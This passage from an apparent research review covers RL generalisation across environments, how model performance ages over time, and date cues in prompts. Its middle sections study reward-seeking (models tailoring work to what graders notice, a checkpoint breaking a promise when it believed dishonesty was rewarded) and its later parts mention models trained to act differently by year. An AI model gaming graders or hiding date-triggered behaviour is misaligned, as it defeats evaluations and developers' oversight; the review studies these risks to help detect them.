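They then kept the number of artificial problems at 20,000 and varied the number of environments. One model trained on a single environment, in which it wrote programs to match given inputs and outputs. Another trained on 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The model trained on four environments did significantly better on mathematics benchmarks, although neither model had trained on mathematics.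 On coding benchmarks, it did slightly worse with a single attempt but was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

Variety in the training tasks may explain less of the gain in mathematics than it seems to. Predicting a program's output by hand is closer to arithmetic than writing a program is, so the output-prediction environment alone might account for most of the gain. Training a third model on 20,000 output-prediction problems would have shown whether it does. A program can also check the answers in all four environments and in the mathematics problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks without such answers, such as those involving leases.

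### Transfer between agent environments

Agents improve mostly in the environments they were trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately in each of five text-based environments, then tested each trained model in all five. The environments were: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving objects around a grid (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100.

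| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training on only the easier shopping tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

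Transfer was strongest where two environments required the same skill. Before training, the agent tended to paste a shopper's whole request into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, which helps explain its 18.5-point gain on WebShop.

The 18.3-point loss after BabyAI training seems to come from a shortcut. Unlike WebShop, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. Liu and Sjoqvist call this explanation plausible but untested. Testing it would require training agents that differ only in whether they see the list.

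The number of training environments is a poor measure of breadth, because adding a second environment did not always help and the order of training mattered. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI cut this to 23.0, below the 28.6 it scored before any training. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA beat agents trained on the same two in reverse order by 15.6 points on TextCraft and 10.0 on ALFWorld.

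An agent trained on all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, scored well on all of them and mostly kept its earlier skills. This is encouraging for developers who can build the environments they need. It is not evidence of transfer, because no unfamiliar environment was left to test.

### Which environments do the least damage

Training an agent in one environment can also make it worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The model had already learned from example transcripts, which gave it some ability in all four. Whichever environment it was then trained in, its success rate fell in each of the other three. The last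 column below shows the average drop for each training environment.

| Trained on | Average length of a state (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment better preserves an agent's other abilities if the agent has to sift through a lot of information and plan many steps ahead, and that realism matters less. For example, an agent trained on Sokoban's abstract grid scored 13.0% on SciWorld, while one trained on ALFWorld, which involves much the same kind of work as SciWorld, scored 10.0%.

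Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They did rule out one simple alternative, that the ALFWorld agent lost more of its other abilities just because training had changed it more. It had improved by 60.6 points on its own task, and the Sokoban agent by only 35.7. When they trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68.4 points, it still kept its other abilities better than the ALFWorld agent did.

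They also tested the role of information directly, by adding irrelevant text to half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, the agent might read that a monitor in the room is showing a shopping page. The goal, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. Combined success in the other environments rose by 33.4% for the WebShop agent, 7.0% for the ALFWorld agent and 5.7% for the Sokoban agent. These gains recovered nearly all of what the WebShop agent had lost, but only about a sixth of the ALFWorld agent's loss. Irrelevant text is easy to add, so it is probably worth including, but it doesn't replace training on new kinds of task.

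A narrow selection at an earlier stage can undo some of the benefit of breadth later. The example transcripts covered every environment except Sokoban. Training on WebShop barely changed the Sokoban score without the transcripts (up 2.4% in relative terms), but cut it by 36.2% with them. In the environments they covered, the transcripts instead reduced the loss. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell by 11.2% with the transcripts and 56.4% without.

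Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains in unfamiliar environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses. For example, training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores from 28.6 to 34.3 in the first study and lowered them from 38.3 to 30.5 in the second. The reason is unclear, but the studies differed in their base models and earlier training, and either difference could be responsible.

### Do reasons carry further than examples?

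Making training tasks resemble the test is the most direct approach, but it can raise test scores without improving the model's behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of their test scenarios had little effect on Claude's misbehaviour unless the examples included ethical reasons.

To generate examples that included reasons, they added instructions to the prompt, then removed those instructions before training so that the model had to learn to raise the ethical considerations unprompted. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference. Answer quality may explain it, because the instructions that drew out ethical reasoning also produced better answers. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

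Training on the near-copies also made the test a poor guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5's conduct elsewhere. After Anthropic trained the model on them, it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer relying on the test would have been less likely to notice the remaining problem.

Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement-learning environments built around harmful chat requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, yet the training substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests. As with the irrelevant text in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the developer could broaden the environment without inventing a new task or grader.

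Developers can also train a model on explanations before showing it any examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents and stories, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also substantially reduced agentic misbehaviour by training on documents about a model's specification.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning on traits such as honesty improves behaviour in many fields. They succeeded on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including in fields left out of training, but the effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

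### The case against variety

A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader will score highly, rather than the task as intended. Training on a wide variety of tasks may encourage reward-seeking, because it is useful in every environment that has a grader.

The argument is about selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process in which patterns of thought gain influence if they lead to behaviour that earns reward. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its grader, R₁ the average reward on those attempts, and R₀ the average on the rest. In the simplest model of selection, which biologists call the replicator equation, one training step changes the share by about

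Δp = η · p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where η is the size of the step. Everything after η is the covariance between the habit and the reward. If reasoning about the grader is worth an extra 0.1 in reward and η is 1, the share grows by 0.1 percentage points per step when it stands at 1%, and by 2.5 points when it stands at 50%. A rare habit spreads slowly at first even when it pays, and a habit that never appears cannot spread at all.

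The reward difference changes during training because the model is also learning to do each task well without thinking about the grader. Spreading training across many environments slows that learning. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. With a single environment, all of them train the skills it needs. With 100 environments, each gets 100 attempts. If an attempt in another environment counts for a twentieth as much towards these local skills, each environment's skills get the equivalent of 595 attempts. If it counts for half as much towards guessing what a grader will reward, that habit gets the equivalent of 5,050.

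Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. The researchers want it to help identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. They checked the framework on several models and training methods.

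The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, which describes the competition in more detail. Each attempt either involves reward-seeking or relies on a local skill. The AI can eventually reach a perfect score with either approach, and it improves faster at an approach the more often it uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. Progress in one environment also carries over to others, so adding environments speeds up learning of whatever transfers well.

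In this model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can take over, given enough environments. Each tenfold drop in the tendency's starting frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. Simulations with differing environments gave the same qualitative result, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The result depends mostly on those conditions. The toy model assumes that learning ordinary task skills does not improve a reward-seeker's performance. This is unrealistic, since a reward-seeker that has worked out what the grader rewards must still write the program. The author argues that dropping this assumption would favour reward-seeking, because the reward-seeker would benefit from ordinary skills too. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if reward-seeking depends on local skill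 anyway, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. Both could be right in different environments, depending on how much a model gains by studying the grader.

Another commenter observed that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the habit that gets 5,050 need not be a bad one. Broad training selects for general strategies, which is both the reason to want it and the reason to worry about it.

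### Evidence from o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model give the same answers whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies used a feature f:

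grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

In both terms, the other authority's preference is the opposite of the grader's. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority addresses an obvious alternative explanation, that the model uses comprehensions more often only because it has read a lot about them.

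Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. Later checkpoints had therefore become more sensitive to graders specifically, not just better at absorbing information from documents.

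The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief made little difference for the early checkpoint.

The measure also worked on models whose inclinations the researchers knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its graders had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. When the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, each model's largest gap in short Python tasks favoured the authority it was trained to please.

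This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run, and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the increase only on some coding and alignment tasks. It also doesn't test the effect of variety, because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received. Testing the toy model's hypothesis would take several runs with the same amount of computing and different numbers of environments.

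*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 using the same method, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every training run of this kind produces a reward-seeker.

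Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. Højmark and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Neither result measures reward-seeking directly, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

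### Sound and flawed rewards

If every grader is right, a model that does what the user wants earns the same reward as one that does what it thinks the grader wants, so R₁ − R₀ is zero. Broad training then removes the local shortcuts that compete with these two behaviours, but doesn't favour either one. The developer gets good behaviour on a wider range of tasks, at least where the model believes that something like its grader is present. Broad training doesn't determine what the model does when it believes that nobody is grading.

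A better starting point helps here. If training on principles and reasons has already made helpfulness the more common motive, reinforcement learning with sound rewards gives the model no incentive to abandon it. (Reward-seeking could still gain ground if thinking about the grader helped the model to understand difficult tasks.)

Now suppose that graders can be fooled on 5% of tasks, and that fooling them raises the reward on those tasks from 0.4 to 1. Reward-seeking then has an average advantage of 0.03 across all tasks. In the replicator model with η set to 1, this small advantage is enough to take reward-seeking from 1% of attempts to half in about 150 steps.

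Variety makes this worse if each environment has a different flaw. One grader may accept a program that detects the test and prints the expected answer, another may overrate long reports, and a third may never open the files an agent says it has written. Training on all three can favor a general habit of tailoring work to what the grader will notice over a narrow trick that works on only one. In a single flawed environment, the model might learn just the narrow trick, which would do less harm elsewhere.

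Checking each grader before adding its environment is slower but safer. A developer who adds 100 environments with hastily built graders may replace the model's many small shortcuts with one general one. Højmark and colleagues also recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, because a model that has learned to do what graders reward may do well on the final safety evaluations for that reason.

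### Cost, privacy and rare tasks

Reinforcement learning for agents requires an environment that the model can act in, a reward, and several attempts at each task. Simulated environments are expensive to build, and Liu and colleagues note that building them may be infeasible for proprietary domains. Records of real customer work can only partly replace them. Xi and colleagues' agents made eight attempts at every task so that training could favour the better ones, but a log of a customer's session contains only one attempt, usually by an older version of the model. To run the other seven, the developer has to recreate the customer's files and tools and guess how the customer would have replied to a different draft.

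Artificial tasks cost less to produce. In Sancaktar and colleagues' method, a strong model writes a coding problem, then makes it harder or easier over several rounds based on how often the same model solves it when set to reason less. This yielded about four times as many usable problems as writing each one in a single step. But the method gets its correct answers by running programs, and there is no comparable way to get correct answers for tasks involving a lease.

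Privacy limits how closely training can match real work. If a law firm sends an AI assistant a client's lease, deleting the names may not hide the client, because the address, the rent or an unusual clause could identify them. Deleting those details too may remove what made the lease difficult to draft. A model trained on the full document might repeat parts of it to another customer. The firm may also have no right to let the developer train on its client's lease.

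Data from customers who opt in would still lack much of the confidential work, because hobbyists and students may agree to share their requests more readily than law firms and hospitals. Lawyers could instead write fictional cases for the developer, but these would reflect what the lawyers think is typical. A firm could also fine-tune a private copy of the model on its own files, but this would improve only that copy.

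Even a developer with a large budget can't build a training environment for every rare type of task. Suppose that 100 common types of task make up half of all requests, and that the other half is spread evenly over 50,000 rare types. Building one environment for each common type covers 50% of requests, but each additional percentage point takes another 1,000 environments. The developer therefore has to rely on transfer for most rare tasks. It could measure transfer by picking 250 rare types at random, training on 200 of them and testing on the other 50. If scores on those 50 barely improve, building another few hundred similar environments is unlikely to help with the remaining 49,750.

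## How model performance changes as the world moves on

A developer can't train a model in March on the tasks it will get in September, so a deployed model always relies on somewhat outdated training data. How much this matters depends on what has changed since the data ended, which could include facts, vocabulary, opinions, software tools, the people who use the model or the mix of requests they send. A model with a search tool can look up some of these changes while it works.

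### What a model can look up

Facts and tools are the easiest to look up. If a programmer asks for the newest version of a library, the coding assistant can search the web, and if a function has changed, it can read the documentation or run the program and see the error. It only has to treat its own answer as possibly out of date. Tests also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks had outdated answers, so a model could lose marks for giving the current one.

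A model can look up a new word but may miss a change in what a familiar phrase is associated with. For example, "neural network attack" was once used mostly in computer security and later became common in machine learning. A model that sorts papers by title would find no unfamiliar word in that phrase to prompt a search. Surveys provide data on opinions, but the data can be years old by the time anyone asks about them.

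A model can't work out who its users are or what mix of requests they send, because a single request reveals little about the others. The mix matters when a request is ambiguous and the model has to guess the most likely answer. Among American politicians, for example, Republicans posted more than twice as many tweets as Democrats in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that learned in 2015 to guess "Republican" when in doubt would usually guess wrong in 2020, unless the developer found the new ratio in its logs and told the model.

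There is much more evidence about the effects of changing facts, vocabulary and opinions than about the effects of changing tools, users and requests in deployed assistants. Most of this evidence comes from models without a search tool, so it probably overstates how much a modern assistant's performance drops when facts change.

### Models trained on a single year of text

One way to measure how models age is to train otherwise identical models on data from different years and test each on every year. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, did this with three large collections of web pages, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens.

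If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the *excess loss* is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term corrects for differences in difficulty between years, as Iovine and colleagues did by comparing against retrained models. For example, if a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 2.9 on text from 2020, and a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 2.7, the older model's excess loss is 0.2. It typically gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower than the newer model does.

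In all three collections, a model's excess loss, measured against a model trained on the test year, grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test data. Excess loss grew faster when the test year came after the training year, as it always does in deployment, than when it came before.

Part of this asymmetry may come from how the collections date their pages. They use the year a page was downloaded, but *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a page downloaded in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The training data for a model trained on 2020 downloads therefore includes plenty of old text, while the data for one trained on 2013 downloads includes nothing written after 2013. Some of the measured shift also comes from changes in which pages were downloaded rather than changes in the web. In 2017 the project that supplies the pages widened its coverage, and the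 number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

Yan and colleagues trained twelve larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters each and strict yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They tested the models on news headlines about listed companies, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity started to rise around each model's cutoff and continued to rise steadily.

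By contrast, the age of the data made little difference on general tests of common sense, science and following instructions. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 and the 2024 model 41.8. Most of these questions have the same answer in any year, and the models are also too weak for some of the tests to show a decline. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 23% to 24%, while guessing would give 25%.

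The same models show why scores on old material can be too high. Yan and colleagues had them judge whether headlines from 2014 to 2024 were good or bad news for a company's share price. When each model judged only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model judged the headlines from every year, the figure was 0.330, but that model had an unfair advantage because its training data covered the period in which those share prices moved. Some of the drop after a cutoff therefore comes from losing this advantage, and a developer who compares scores from before and after the cutoff will overestimate the decay.

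### Rates of decay on different tasks

Performance declines over time much faster on some tasks than on others, which average loss on web text does not show. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on eight tasks. They kept each test period fixed, varied the period of the training data, and fitted a straight line to the drop in performance as the gap between the two periods grew. Performance fell fastest on identifying a politician's party from a tweet, at 7.72 points per time step, and slowest on predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, at 0.26. The steps differ in length between tasks, so the comparison is rough. Performance on sorting the names in tweets into people, places and organisations fell by only 0.96 points per step, so the rate of decline can differ greatly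 even between two tasks that use text from the same website.

Their results don't all fit the finding that prediction forward in time is harder. On tweets, the loss was larger going backward. A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, 29.6 points below the 78.0 of a model trained on 2020 tweets. On tweets from 2015, the 2020 model scored 45.8, which was 45.6 points below the 2015 model's 91.4. For classifying scientific terms, the loss was 15.3 points going forward from the 1980s and 1990s to 2010–2016, and 7.6 points going backward. Forward prediction tends to be harder in web text, but a developer shouldn't assume that this holds for every task.

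When Luu and colleagues trained the 2015 model on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it, its score on 2020 tweets rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, so new vocabulary seems to explain little of the loss. More of it probably came from the new balance between the parties and from changes in which words went with which party. The model could learn those changes only from newly labelled tweets.

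*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six tasks whose data span between 7 and 84 years. With standard training, accuracy fell by 4 points on satellite images and by 18.5 points on school portraits. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the scores for standard training imply a drop of about 11.5 points, or 15% in relative terms. Even that is larger than a typical split date would produce, because Yao and colleagues tried several split dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest gap.

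### Opinions that change while the model's answer stays the same

A model can also be out of date about things that its training data covered. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) took questions that international surveys had asked in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. The study asked six language models to predict what percentage of people chose each answer in each year. It compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far responses have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The real change in opinion is W(G_old, G_new), where G is the survey result, and the change the model predicts is W(P_old, P_new), where P is its prediction.

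The models underestimated how much opinion changed over time. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave similar answers for both years. Where opinion had changed at least moderately, the predictions for the two years were both closer to the survey from the same one of those years in 80% to 87% of pairs. When opinion changed more, the models more often predicted the right direction but a smaller share of the change.

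Naming the year in the question rarely helped overall, because it improved between 20% and 44% of predictions, depending on the model, and harmed a similar share. The clearest exception was very large changes, where naming the older year helped on average. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found a similar result with newer models and a different measure, a country's position on a map of cultural values. Naming the country cut Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.493 to 0.177, and adding the year gave an error of 0.182.

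When the question named no year, a model's answer best matched the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the models favour the past than it sounds, because an answer to a question with three surveys would match the newest one a third of the time by chance. But it shows that the models don't strongly favour the present, so adding recent text to the training data may not be enough to make a model answer as of today.

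### How quickly a test score goes out of date

Developers choose between models using test scores, which also become outdated. Thomas and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on 12 time-stamped datasets. They also ran six of the models in a "thinking" mode, making 19 configurations in all. The tasks included classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. The models had no tools or web access.

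A fixed model's score can rise or fall as the material gets newer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did better on later years of StreamingQA, which asks about news from 2007 to 2020, and worse on later years of SCIDOCA, which asks the model to match papers to missing citations. The rise can't mean that the models improved, since the same model answered every question. Perhaps the web has more text about recent news. The fall may be due to longer reference lists, which make SCIDOCA harder because the candidates are all the works that a paper cites.

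Whether performance rose or fell, more recent scores predicted it better. Thomas and colleagues used scores from one to eight years earlier as predictions of each year's score, and the errors grew steadily as the gap widened. Monthly scores followed the same pattern over gaps of up to 48 months, with no age at which they suddenly became useless, and the largest errors grew fastest.

The usual practice is to pool all the old questions into one score. The table compares the average error of this method, in percentage points, with that of alternatives that use the questions' dates. Exponential smoothing is an average that gives recent scores more weight, and Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model.

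| Prediction based on | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest score instead of the pooled score cut the error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly scores. Smoothing probably helps with monthly scores because a single month's score is noisy. In absolute terms, the gain over the pooled score is about one point or less, so the pooled score would be good enough for many purposes.

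On LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems from May 2023 to April 2025, the latest month's score predicted the next month's score better than the pooled average did. The pooled average was off by 15.5 points and the latest score by 8.5. Older problems may have leaked into the models' training data and inflated the average, but the latest score still had 39% less error than the average when Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's training cutoff.

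Old scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In a task of classifying papers by title, Llama-3.1-70B had the best historical average in all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3-32B in thinking mode performed best in 10 of them. The latest monthly score was a more accurate forecast than the historical average, but it identified the best model less often, because most of its advantage came from reducing errors that affected every model equally.

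### Preparing a model for data that do not exist yet

Even if a model's scores are predictable, a developer may not be able to predict how the data will change and train for it in advance. Yao and colleagues tested 13 training methods, including several meant to find patterns that hold in every period, and none was consistently better than standard training. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data, raised accuracy at predicting hospital readmissions from 61.3% to 66.4%. But it lowered the score for predicting deaths from 72.9 to 62.1.

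Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to estimate the future model directly. They fine-tuned a model on one period after another and saved a checkpoint each time, so that θₜ is the set of parameters after period t. One method averages the past checkpoints. Another assumes that the parameters will keep moving the way they last moved:

θ_future = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

where α sets how far to go. The table shows average accuracy on later periods, in per cent, for four of the *Wild-Time* datasets.

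| | School portraits | News headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Standard training on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| Average of past checkpoints | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

In every case, the latest checkpoint was the best or within half a point of the best, and extrapolation came last. Shrinking all the latest parameters slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.957, was the only method that never did noticeable harm. On news text, this reduced perplexity two years ahead from 7.66 to 7.59. On the four datasets in the table, the tuned multiplier was 1, which leaves the latest checkpoint unchanged.

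Extrapolation failed even when Madaan and colleagues allowed themselves to tune α on future data. The best value changed erratically from month to month and was sometimes negative, which means stepping backwards. One reason is that many different sets of parameters make a neural network behave identically, so the difference between two checkpoints is partly accidental. Extrapolation worked well in a simulation with linear regression, where each behaviour has only one set of parameters and the true parameters followed a smooth curve. The neural network experiments used models of at most 770 million parameters. Larger models might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason why size would remove the ambiguity in the parameters.

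Thomas and colleagues succeeded at forecasting because they had the easier job of predicting a score, which is one number per period. Such a forecast helps a developer decide which model to deploy or when to replace it, but it doesn't make any model better at future tasks. In Madaan and colleagues' news experiment, a model last trained in January 2012 ended up with perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month, and no method that used only old data closed a gap of that size.

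### Gradual decay and sudden change

Nearly all of these curves are smooth, but averaging alone can produce a smooth curve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each about a different software library, and one release of each library changes the correct answer, on a random day within ten years. Each answer the model gives goes from right to wrong overnight, but the model's average score falls by about 10 points a year in almost a straight line.

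Researchers have also selected for gradual change, which partly explains why the published curves are smooth. Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance fell gradually, and they excluded one on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance dropped suddenly in 2017. A model trained on data up to 2016 scored 0.357 on later years, compared with 0.724 when its training data included examples from those years. Luu and colleagues left sudden events such as the COVID-19 pandemic to future work.

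The failures are also mostly passive, since nothing in these experiments gave a model a reason to respond to a late date. Thomas and colleagues' 19 models did go through post-training, but several of the datasets end in 2019 or 2020, years before any of those models were trained. Those datasets therefore can't show how a model behaves once it notices that a task is from after its training.

A smooth record therefore does little to rule out an active failure that begins at a particular date. Suppose a model scores 61%, 60% and 60% on three successive years of tasks and refuses everything that looks newer, as Barzdukas and colleagues' artificial model did. Every method in the forecasting table would predict a score near 60% for the fourth year, but the true score would be zero. More years of history wouldn't help, because the refusal doesn't affect the earlier scores.

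A sudden drop does not prove that a failure is active. The drug model's inputs described only a drug and a protein, with no date for it to react to, so new kinds of compound or protein are a more likely cause. An active failure could also be mistaken for ordinary ageing. If a model put in slightly less effort the newer a task looked, its scores would decline gradually.

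## How models detect the date, and whether date cues can be hidden

An active failure over time depends on cues to how new a task is, so an obvious precaution is to remove those cues and make new tasks look like old ones. Whether this works depends on how many cues a task contains and how much a model can infer from the ones the developer misses.

### Date cues, from plain to subtle

The most obvious cue is a date stated in the user's message or the system prompt. Timestamps on files and log entries are nearly as obvious, and a program can find most of them by their format. Version numbers are harder to identify, because "3.12" could be a library's version or a price. Cited papers, named events and product names have no fixed format, so finding them takes some knowledge of the subject. The subtlest cue is the state of a project. If half the files in a codebase use a new interface, the company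 is probably partway through switching to it, and anyone who knows when the switch began can roughly date the request.

A detail that nobody could have known before a certain date gives an earliest possible date for the whole prompt. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) defines the earliest date for a claim c as

τ(c) = inf{t : c ∈ K(t), or c is derivable from K(t)}

where K(t) is the knowledge available at time t and "inf" picks out the earliest such time. The paper uses τ to catch models that rely on later knowledge when they "forecast" past events, but the same function can date a prompt. If a prompt contains the claims c₁, …, cₙ, it can't be older than the largest τ(cᵢ). Fifty details from 2020 and one from July 2026 therefore give an earliest date of July 2026, and a developer who removes all but one recent detail may have achieved very little.

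A text that doesn't mention a development is more likely to predate it, but could still be newer. Suppose half of all bug reports written after a major release mention something from it. If a report mentions nothing from the release, the odds that it was written afterward fall by half. If a report mentions none of five independent developments of this kind, the odds that it was written after all five fall to 1/32 of what they were.

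A model can apply this reasoning only to developments it has learned about. A function that appeared after the model's training data ended is merely unfamiliar, and so is one from a private library written in 2019. A process inside the model that responds to unfamiliarity would therefore respond to both shift over time and shift across tasks.

### Evidence from internal activations

Researchers can test whether a model's internal activations contain information about time by training a probe, a simple classifier, on them. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes could tell past events from future ones, relative to the model's training, with 90% accuracy. So the activations at least roughly separate past from future, although this result doesn't show that the model uses that information.

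A model's activations may also encode when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set was about different historical figures, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model could not recognise them from pretraining. They then asked the model about each string and averaged the activations for each set. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

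Probes could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names held out of the probes' training. In a version of the experiment with two sets, the model itself learned to report which set a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy. Training again on an old set moved that set's average to the "most recent" end of the line, while names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, probes still separated the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

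Scrubbing a prompt can't remove this signal, because it comes from the model's parameters. A prompt with no date might still mention a library that appeared only in the model's latest round of training, or never. The signal is much weaker for individual training examples, though. When both sets covered the same people and differed only in the questions, probes reached about 60%, and mixed training erased the difference entirely. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and rather artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the signal unless they are trained to.

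Models can learn to act on a date they detect. Barzdukas and colleagues, among others, have trained models to behave differently depending on the year stated in the prompt.

### The year a model takes for granted

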